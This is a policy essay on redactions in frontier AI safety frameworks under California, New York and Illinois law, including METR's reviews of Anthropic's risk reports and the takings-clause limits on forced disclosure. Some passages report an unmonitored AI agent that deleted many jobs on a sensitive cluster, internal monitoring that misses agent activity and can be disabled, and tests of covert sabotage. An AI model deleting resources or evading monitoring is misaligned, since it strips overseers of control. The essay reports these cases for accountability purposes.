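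New York's act has no whistleblower section. San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Few redactions would be that dangerous in themselves, but the law also protects reports of suspected legal violations.

An employee in either state could probably give the attorney general the redacted passage. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would protect the employee if they did so in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law. This may currently be the most practical way for the state to see a redacted passage, but it depends on an employee being willing to risk their career.

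Developers can also share the full text voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which says the company "may" give unredacted versions to outside testers or "appropriate government agencies", leaving it free to refuse. The paper gave the company only 10% for involving external auditors, partly because the framework did not make clear which documents it meant.

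### What New York's new office could require

New York may be able to restore its old right of access without passing another law. Section 1429 of the act, published as New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules and to consider additional reporting requirements, such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

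The section doesn't specify whether developers would send the redacted or the unredacted framework. The office can already read the redacted version on the developer's website, so a rule would achieve little unless it covered the full text. But the original RAISE Act required developers to send officials a redacted copy as well as publish it, so the legislature has asked for a seemingly redundant filing before.

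The right to redact should not prevent such a rule. In the New York State Senate text, that right applies when a developer "publishes" documents, and sending a framework to the office is not publication. A developer might argue that the office may only "consider" new requirements, not impose them. That argument seems strained, because the preceding sentence of the act lets the office adopt rules to implement it.

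Confidentiality would be a bigger problem. The New York State Senate exempted incident reports and internal-use reports from public records requests but did not mention frameworks. To keep frameworks confidential, the office would have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's public records law, which cover trade secrets and some security information but are easier to dispute. It might prefer, then, to inspect the full text without keeping a copy.

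Registration gives the office another, weaker tool. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the specific items listed are the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people. This section is too narrow to support a demand for the redacted passages, but the office could perhaps ask whether a framework contains redactions and on what grounds. One of the contact people must receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies, though the section doesn't require the developer to answer them.

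All of this depends on an office that New York is still setting up. EconoTimes identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the first full-time appointment in September, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November. The act sets no deadline for rules. It makes large developers pay the office's costs, so New York could hire people to examine redactions without taking money from other services.

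The attorney general's new enforcement unit has a broader job. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will enforce the state's AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) also lists data privacy, digital scams and online safety as part of its work. The unit may give a questionable redaction in a safety framework less attention than a scam with identifiable victims.

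If New York collected unredacted frameworks, it might be able to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. New York's act already lets the office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. It does not mention sharing frameworks, so the office would need to cover that in its rule.

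### Outside auditors in California and Illinois

California has no comparable rulemaking power. Its Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers can follow instead of the state's. A right to read redacted passages would therefore need a new statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the act because it "lacks updateability", and argued that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards. It also noted that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and so should be able to amend the act fairly quickly.

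Singer, Ziosi and colleagues overstate California's current ability to verify companies' claims, at least for redacted passages. But they also say the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, which it has begun to do. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports on two laws from September. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors. SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire an auditor.

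Newsom now wants to make outside oversight compulsory. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The main recommendations do not give officials a right to read redacted passages, but a verifier could hardly do the job without reading them.

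Carrying this out will fall to Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An amendment to the redaction clause could easily fit into that legislation, although lawmakers may be more interested in the proposed power to shut down dangerous models.

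Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require an independent audit every year, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) notes. The audits will cover safety practices for frontier models, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that its drafters modelled it on the California and New York bills.

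An auditor cannot properly judge a company's safety practices while parts of its safety framework are blacked out. The audits should therefore let at least one outsider read the full text. If a developer uses the same framework nationwide, readers in California and New York could benefit too.

An auditor who can read the redacted text may still not object to its removal. An Illinois bill that Hattingh examined in 2025 would have required auditors to assess compliance with the redaction rules and allowed the attorney general to request the unredacted text. He doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to resolve difficult trade-secret claims, which require evidence and argument. Auditors would be better at catching obvious mistakes, such as redacting a method the company has already described on its blog.

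### Hattingh's challenge procedure

Hattingh wants the state to be able to contest redactions directly. He suggests a procedure with four steps:

1. The developer submits its redactions to the attorney general and justifies them.
2. The attorney general evaluates the claims against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general disputes a trade-secret claim, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest another way to disclose enough information.
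4. The developer releases the updated document.

He leaves several choices to lawmakers. They could require the attorney general to review every redaction or only authorize the attorney general to do so, and they could make redactions easier or harder for the developer to justify. They could also have an independent body do the reviews instead.

Companies in other industries already face similar challenges to their secrecy claims. Hattingh cites the federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking, which may require a company to show that its secrets qualify for protection. The federal chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge, which would work well for AI frameworks. A researcher who noticed a suspicious redaction could ask the state to examine it, and would be more likely to get an answer that way than by complaining online.

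Nobody can test a secrecy claim without seeing the secret, and the procedure would remove that basic obstacle. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem for software, using the example of a breathalyser whose code was supposedly proprietary. When the code was disclosed, it consisted mostly of general algorithms that arguably did not qualify as a trade secret. The developer should bear the burden of proof because it holds the evidence.

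The challenge Hattingh outlines, though, applies only to trade secrets. A developer with a weak trade-secret claim could write "public safety" in the note and avoid the hearing. The procedure should therefore cover every ground for redaction, which would make the reviewer's job harder. A lawyer can assess whether a company kept a method confidential, but needs a biologist to assess whether the method would help someone make a weapon. An independent body with scientific staff would handle the security grounds better than an attorney general's office. The procedure would also need an exception for classified information, like the one for federal law in the original RAISE Act.

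The procedure could also encourage developers to redact more at first. If the only consequence of losing a challenge is having to restore the passage, a cautious lawyer will redact everything doubtful and let the state decide. Occasional checks would not deter this under the present penalties. In the earlier example of a doubtful $5 million secret, redaction was cheaper unless the chance of a $1 million fine exceeded about 56%. If an office examined one redaction in ten at random, the chance of a fine from these checks would be at most 10%.

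The state would do better to review every document. If the industry publishes around seventy a year, as estimated earlier, a small team could review them all. Developers might still redact too much, but the public would see the wrongly redacted text within months. The state could reserve fines for claims that had no reasonable basis, so that a company that made an honest mistake would only have to restore the text.

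The review should happen after publication so that it does not delay the model's release. The developer also needs time to go to court before it has to publish the passage, a stage Hattingh's outline does not cover. A lawsuit could easily outlast a model that the developer replaces within a year, and the public would then read about the test when it no longer mattered. Lawmakers could limit the delay by giving the developer a few weeks to ask a judge to block publication and requiring it to publish if the judge refused.

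No version of the procedure would cover material that the developer never put in the document. A company that expects the state to review each redaction has another reason to write vaguely, and California's general wording lets it do so. The procedure would therefore do more good in New York, where frameworks must be detailed. It also would not help when a genuine trade secret conceals a serious risk, because the developer would win the challenge. Hattingh thinks a public-interest exception is even more important than the procedure, partly for this reason.

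New York could probably create much of the procedure by regulation. A rule under section 1429 could require developers to send the office their unredacted frameworks with a reason for each redaction. The office could question the reasons and hear the developer's response. It could not fine a developer for an unjustified redaction, because the act leaves that to the attorney general. But a developer that refused to restore a passage would risk a lawsuit from the attorney general, who would already have read the passage with the office's help.

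## What developers have removed so far

The best-documented redactions of 2026 are in Anthropic's risk reports. METR read five of the redacted passages and broadly accepted Anthropic's reasons for removing them. METR seems to have learned more from facts that Anthropic had left out without marking the omissions.

Neither state requires these reports. Anthropic publishes them under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. In a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the policy's current version, Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks". It released its framework for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Anthropic adds that a risk report "may serve some regulatory requirements", so the redaction clause could apply to parts of one. Mostly, though, these redactions show what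 a developer does under rules it set for itself.

These redactions don't show that Anthropic redacts more than OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, because a company that publishes 186 pages about its own weaknesses has more to redact than one that publishes twenty. The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had released anything comparable about their own safeguards.

### Redactions that Anthropic marked

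| Anthropic's document | Marked redactions | Outside review of the redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Five passages | METR read all five |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Include an entire appendix | METR reviewed one section, but Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any redactions |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Include weaknesses in monitoring, caveats on security controls and an entire incident | Anthropic's oversight trust has not requested one |

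Each of the five redactions in the sabotage report has a footnote. One of them, in a passage about how reliably the model performs complex tasks, reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection." This is hardly more informative than the empty notes in the invented example earlier. Intellectual property includes patents and copyrighted text, which are often public, so the phrase doesn't amount to a claim that the removed text is a trade secret. The footnote also doesn't indicate how much was removed, since "some content" could mean a number or a page.

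Anthropic made the full text available to its technical employees generally and asked every internal and external reviewer to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Those employees could therefore compare the full and published versions and recognise an unjustified removal. Engineers at a company that showed the full text only to its lawyers could not make that comparison.

The table of contents in Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". The next appendix starts on the same page, so readers can't tell from the page numbers how much Anthropic removed. They can guess at the subject from the neighbouring appendices, which cover the company's protection levels and the security of its model weights. In a document published under SB 53, Anthropic would need a reason for hiding the title as well as the text, and a general title would rarely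 reveal much.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to redact its risk reports, for example to remove details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. Training methods can often qualify as trade secrets. Redacting a partner's identity is harder to justify under SB 53, because a promise of confidentiality does not count as a law the developer must comply with. A developer that followed the same practice in its SB 53 framework might therefore make redactions the act doesn't allow.

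In the August report, Anthropic admits that its automated monitoring of AI agents inside the company misses some of their activity and can be disabled in simple ways. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic says it redacted them to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is the difficult case for the cybersecurity ground, in which part of the threat comes from the developer's own models. The explanation is still a good one, because readers can see what kind of information is missing and how publishing it could do harm. It also implies that the redaction should end once Anthropic has fixed the weaknesses.

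Anthropic also redacted caveats about how it protects its model weights. It lists ten security controls, such as hardware security keys and a rule that two people must approve access. Six of the ten have a redacted caveat, and Anthropic doesn't identify which six. This makes the list less reassuring than it looks, but the redaction is easy to defend because naming the six would show a thief where to start. Anthropic was candid in giving the number, since it could have removed the caveats and let readers assume that all ten controls worked exactly as described.

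Anthropic's removal of an entire incident is harder to defend. An instance of its own model, Mythos 5, criticised the removal after reviewing it with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the 24-minute review rated the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and said Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. If so, Anthropic removed more than it needed to, and SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions in the documents it covers.

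A company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside judge, and the review opens with an acknowledgment of this conflict of interest. But the criticisms are harder to dismiss because Anthropic called them fair. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk reports but has not done so.

Avoiding embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main reason for these redactions, because Anthropic left in plenty of embarrassing details. It disclosed that it had raised its risk rating largely because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that one of its monitors had sampled only 0.2% of the traffic where those incidents occurred. It also reported that an unmonitored agent had deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and that staff learned of the agent only because of the deletion. Still,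 readers can't rule out that the incident it removed was worse.

### How METR judged five redactions

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR assessed the redactions on four criteria, only two of which have a counterpart in SB 53.

| METR's question | Its answer | Counterpart in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What are the nature and scope of the redactions? | Five passages, each with a footnote | The note must describe their "character" |
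| Are the stated reasons right? | Broadly, though one should also have mentioned operational security | The note must give a "justification" |
| Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's? | Yes, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost | None, because the test is whether the redaction is "necessary" |
| Do they matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions | None |

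At least one of the five redactions, and perhaps two, would be open to challenge in an SB 53 document. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property. METR accepted that redaction because the passage was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity would not be enough under SB 53, and Anthropic would have to show that the passage was a trade secret. METR's finding would make that difficult because a trade secret is a form of intellectual property, although METR was not applying a legal definition.

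METR also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one redacted passage without much downside. A court might still let a developer withhold it to avoid even a small downside. But a redaction should remove no more than the protection requires, and this one may have removed slightly too much.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The faults in the redactions were modest, but readers could not have found them from the footnotes. The footnotes cited "intellectual property protection" for four passages, and readers could not tell that one of those passages contained no intellectual property.

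Five passages from one company that invited a reviewer are weak evidence about the industry. METR is also less independent than a state inspector would be. For a later review, it signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's text or veto publication. METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions, and the published review was quite critical, so the veto evidently did not protect Anthropic from all unwelcome findings. But if a company did use a veto, the public might never know. METR wants future agreements to allow the company only redactions, which METR could then disclose.

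An outside reader can also improve a document before it comes out. In the October 2025 pilot, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier sabotage report and asked for further evidence. Anthropic revised its report several times as a result, and METR revised its review. A regulator who asked for the full text a year after publication could still check the redactions, but would be too late to prompt changes before publication.

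### Facts left out without a note

Besides the five redacted passages, Anthropic privately gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this other information. The answers influenced METR much more than the redacted passages did, leading it to downgrade one criticism from significant to minor and withdraw another.

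In one example, Anthropic used a model to check whether any of its training tasks might encourage power-seeking, and wrote in its sabotage report that the check had failed to run on "a small minority" of them. METR's review gives the figure as 4%. Anthropic had also done a basic human review of the missed tasks, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Readers of the sabotage report could not have known how large the gap was or how reassuring the human review had been.

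Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a harmful side task without attracting attention. These problems had probably made the model look more capable of sabotage than it was, so Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide them. But METR became slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered problems in the other tests. Companies leave things out for many reasons, including haste, and an omission can mislead readers even when it doesn't favour the company.

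Anthropic made a more serious error in reporting a survey of its staff. In the February risk report, it argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the relevant threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the 16 never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that the other 15 put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%, some only after Anthropic followed up on their first answers.

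METR learned this from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests, because it thought the report's evidence was inadequate. The missing answer was not in the unredacted report either, so a regulator would have needed the survey itself to find it.

Careless wording can also overstate a safeguard. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic clarified in a public changelog that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Before that correction, the document had no mark or gap to make readers question how much the testers had covered.

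Neither state's law would have required a redaction note for any of these facts, because Anthropic had not removed them from a document it was required to publish. California's general wording ("approaches" for frameworks, "summaries" for risk assessments) makes such omissions easier than the July 2025 draft's "specific detail" would have.

From January 2027, New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" will push developers to disclose more, but only in their frameworks. The 4% figure and the unanswered survey question both concern assessments, which both states require transparency reports only to summarise. A developer could write a much more detailed framework for New York and still leave facts like these out of its transparency reports.

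The New York wording should matter more for capability thresholds, which belong in the framework. Google DeepMind once described a threshold for automated AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) points out that a later version refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A developer that blacked out the figure in an SB 53 framework would have to justify hiding something already public. Rewriting the sentence avoids that requirement, but a large developer would have to justify the change if it counted as a material modification.

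A framework with no marked redactions may be less informative than one with several, because its developer may have written it in general terms.

### Studies of the published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first posted in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A low score means the assessors could not find something in the text. The company might not do it, might do it without mentioning it, or might have redacted the description. Unclear drafting can also lower a score. The scores date from before SB 53 took effect, and several of the companies have since revised their frameworks.

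In their November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation. Without an agreed level of detail, outsiders can't easily tell whether a vague paragraph breaks the law or is just brief. This matters less for redactions than for omissions, because a developer needs a legal ground for each redaction however long the document is.

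Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how openly companies change their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Companies published some explanation for eight of the revisions, such as a changelog or an announcement. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only that explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

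The explanations did not describe what had changed for 64% of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions. They omitted 30% of the changes, and for another 34% they mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not how it had changed. The table gives Zhu's results for recent revisions by the five best-known developers.

| Revision | Material changes | Not identified at all | Not identified, or only in general terms |
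|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 42% | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No explanation published | No explanation published |

Zhu did not count redactions, so these figures don't show whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI has marked any. A company can score badly without hiding any of its current framework. Anyone with both the earlier and current versions can compare them, which isn't possible with a redacted passage.

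The study is more useful as evidence of how companies explain changes when the law lets them decide what the explanation contains. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies' explanations didn't identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal the weaker commitments, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe additions. Companies could likewise write fuller redaction notes for the removals that are easiest to defend, without meaning to conceal anything.

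SB 53's requirement that developers justify modifications has not obviously made changes easier to follow. In their explanations, developers failed to identify 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. The latest of them, in June 2026, weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments. SB 53 was in force by then, so if this document is xAI's framework under the act, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification. The act doesn't define "material", and Zhu applied the word to individual commitments where the act applies it to the framework as a whole.

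Zhu's percentages depend on some difficult judgements. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The frameworks the models assessed included Anthropic's own. Two other Claude models disagreed with Zhu so often about whether an explanation had fully or only partly announced a change that agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The effect on the results was modest, though. On the same sample of changes, Zhu's coding gave a rate of 58% and the two models' coding gave 52% and 55%. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments had a larger effect, lowering the overall rate from 64% to 49%.

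Zhu argues that the duty to justify a modification is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. The redaction clause is better drafted because it requires developers to describe the character of a redaction as well as justify it. But if nobody objects to a phrase like "some content", a developer can meet the first requirement while disclosing very little.

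Zhu would rather have companies list every material change or publish a marked-up copy showing all of them. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five material changes, but the accompanying written explanations did not identify two of them. A marked-up copy would also make it easy to spot passages that a company had previously published and then redacted.

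Without a marked-up copy, readers need the earlier version to catch such a redaction, and companies don't always leave earlier versions online. The changelog in Anthropic's SB 53 framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts them. Readers therefore can't check whether the changelog is accurate. They also can't check whether a passage missing from the current text was once public, which would be the simplest proof that a trade-secret claim is false.

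Zhu also found nine files across the industry that companies had replaced without changing the web address or version label. Two of the replacements contained material changes. Zhu recovered fourteen files from the Internet Archive and has published the collection with a digital fingerprint for each file, so others can check later versions against it.

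## Whether a state could later require trade secrets to be disclosed

A challenge procedure would leave genuine trade secrets redacted unless California or New York also required developers to publish them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution complicates such a requirement, because the government must pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can be property. The First Amendment is a separate obstacle, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak.

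Hattingh thinks the redaction clause adds to the first problem. If the law always protects trade secrets now, developers may come to rely on that protection, and courts may later require a state to honor that reliance. How far this is true depends mostly on three cases, about pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices.

### How publishing a secret can take property

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes two tests that courts use. A regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of a property is automatically a taking. If some value remains, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 Supreme Court case:

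- how much the regulation reduces the property's value;
- whether it upsets the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations;
- what character the government's action has, which Musser calls "often mysterious".

Forced publication could automatically count as a taking, because information that everyone knows is no longer a trade secret. But courts developed the automatic test mainly for land, and they disagree about whether it applies to information. Under the *Penn Central* test, the outcome depends largely on what the company could reasonably expect when it invested in the secret or gave it to the state.

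### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and gave the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get the products registered. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' applications, and Monsanto sued.

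The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. It then divided Monsanto's data by when the company had submitted it.

| Date of submission | What the statute provided at the time | Reasonable expectation of secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A guarantee of secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
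| From 1 October 1978 | Disclosure and use on terms set out in the statute | No |

Monsanto lost on the oldest data even though no law had warned it of disclosure. The Court reasoned that pesticides had long attracted public concern and regulation, so the company should have realised that the government might publish its data. It lost on the newest data because it knew the disclosure terms and accepted them in return for registration. Only the explicit 1972 guarantee of confidentiality created an expectation that the government had to honour.

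The Court left the law in force, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government for any data that the government had taken. The Fifth Amendment can therefore require a government to pay for disclosing trade secrets without forbidding the disclosure. Hattingh writes incorrectly that the Court struck down part of the law.

### Philip Morris's cigarette ingredients

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more worrying for a state. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report their ingredients and allowed officials to publish them where this "could reduce risks to public health". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, struck down the law for taking trade secrets without compensation. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down an entire statute on that ground.

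The two judges in the majority gave different reasons for striking down the law. One thought that publishing a secret formula destroyed the whole property right. The other would have applied the automatic test only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The law also had no way to compensate the companies, which Musser considers the reason the whole statute was struck down.

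Hattingh relies on this case because nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy. The company expected it because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. If a tradition is enough to support such an expectation, an exemption that lasts for years could be too. But on Musser's account, only one of the two judges decided the case under the test in which expectations matter. That makes it a weak precedent for a general rule about expectations, and the First Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in California or New York.

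### Oregon's drug prices

The most recent of the three cases, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), does bind federal courts in California, and it favours the states. The drug industry association PhRMA challenged an Oregon law on drug price increases. The law requires manufacturers to report their costs, profits and reasons for an increase to a state agency, which publishes the reports. The agency must withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

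PhRMA argued that every use of this public-interest exception would be a taking unless Oregon paid at the same time. The court rejected that argument, applied the *Penn Central* test, and found that none of the three factors supported PhRMA. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025), the court relied on the pharmaceutical industry's long history of regulation to reject PhRMA's argument about expectations. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed that there was no taking. He reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company could reasonably have expected absolute protection there.

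The ruling gives only limited support to a state that wants to publish AI developers' trade secrets. PhRMA challenged the exception as a whole, so it had to show that the exception was always unconstitutional. A manufacturer whose trade secret Oregon published could still sue over that disclosure, and might win.

The case also suggests how companies behave when secrecy is easy to claim. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. These figures don't show how many claims were unjustified, since the reports cover the kind of financial detail that companies guard. But Oregon had not disclosed any of the claimed secrets, so although its exception helped the state in court, it had not added to public knowledge of drug prices.

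Oregon's victory may not last. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case. One objection, from the property-law blog inversecondemnation, is that nearly every industry is regulated, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could defeat almost any owner's claim. That reasoning is also harder to apply to frontier AI, which has nothing like the regulatory history of medicines or pesticides. A state that wants AI developers to expect disclosure may have to warn them in the statute.

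### Hattingh's public-interest exception

Hattingh proposes requiring developers to disclose some trade secrets now. Under his draft exception, a developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks from a model or about the developer's protocols for managing them. The developer could still redact the information on another ground, such as public safety. The developer would also initially decide for itself whether the exception applied, so the exception would not delay a release.

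Lawmakers could add specific rules to this general one. Hattingh suggests that they might keep model weights exempt but require developers to describe the testing techniques that readers need to know about to judge whether the tests are adequate. In his example of a test whose basic premise reveals everything, the developer would probably have to disclose the premise. This requirement would have changed much less in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, because METR thought the public would have learned little from the redacted passages.

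Other laws already set similar limits. Hattingh cites a California statute that excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania storage tank rules that can require disclosure of public health or environmental information even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal AI liability law would let developers who want its protection redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product.

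The weakness of the exception is that a developer would decide for itself what the public needs to know, and it has a strong incentive to decide that the public needs to know very little. Hattingh accepts that without a way to challenge redactions, the exception might not change them much. He still considers the exception the more important of his two reforms because of its effect on expectations. Oregon's experience supports him on this point, since the state never used its exception but still benefited from having one.

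### Does permission to redact promise secrecy?

The redaction clause gives developers a much weaker assurance than Monsanto received. Monsanto gave the government its data because a statute guaranteed that the data would be kept secret. A developer that redacts a framework keeps the secret text in its own files, so the state never receives it, and neither law contains any promise about what a later legislature may require. Legislatures often amend statutes, and a company normally has no right to keep a regulation from changing.

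SB 53's findings, New York's rulemaking section and Newsom's recommendations also gave developers notice that the rules may tighten. The strongest evidence against a developer claiming surprise is California's training-data law, AB 2013, which Newsom signed a year before SB 53 and which has no trade-secret exemption.

Hattingh's side of the argument has some force, though. Every version of the two laws, like SB 1047 before them, has let developers redact trade secrets. A developer could present this as a tradition like the one in *Philip Morris*. That tradition would be very short in 2027, but the argument would be considerably stronger by 2037 if companies had spent heavily on secret testing methods under the same rule.

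So Hattingh is probably right about the direction of the effect but may overstate its size. A state could also avoid much of the risk without adopting his exception. Musser points out that refusing to promise continued secrecy can protect a government that later discloses secrets. Each act could include a sentence reserving the legislature's right to narrow the trade-secret ground for redaction. That would impose no burden on developers today, and would make it hard for them to say later that they had relied on permanent protection.

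Both laws exempt developers' filings with the state from public records requests. If California later published the summaries of internal-use risk it had received in 2026, a developer whose trade secrets were in them could cite that exemption, which is much closer to the guarantee of confidentiality in *Monsanto*.

### Changing the rule for future documents

*Monsanto* suggests that a state can change the rule for documents that developers have not yet published. The company had no claim over data it submitted after the 1978 law gave it notice of what might happen to the data. But a new document may describe a trade secret that existed before the rule changed. Suppose a developer invents a testing method in 2027, the state narrows the exemption in 2029, and the developer has to describe the method when it releases a model in 2030. The developer's claim may depend on whether its expectation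 dates from publication, when it knew about the narrower exemption, or from the invention, when it invested under the broader one.

The Court in *Monsanto* looked at the date of submission. Hattingh, analysing a lawsuit over AB 2013, looks instead at what the company could expect when it developed the information. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by announcing a change several years before it takes effect, or by exempting methods that developers can prove predate the new law.

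A developer might also object that it never chose to disclose anything, whereas Monsanto received a pesticide registration in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a benefit that the government can trade for property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A state would argue that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is more like a pesticide. Musser notes that scholars disagree about how far governments can attach such conditions to a licence.

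New York may have a slightly easier case because it requires large developers to register before they develop or deploy frontier models there. In California, the argument from choice is stronger for transparency reports, which a developer must publish only when it deploys a model, than for frameworks, which a large developer must publish whether or not it deploys one.

The risk of a successful takings claim would depend on what the state demanded. No court has ruled on any of the measures in this table, so the ratings are estimates.

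| Later measure | Takings risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials read the unredacted text in confidence | Low | The information stays secret from competitors |
| Developers publish secrets they create after the new law | Fairly low | They know the rule before they invest |
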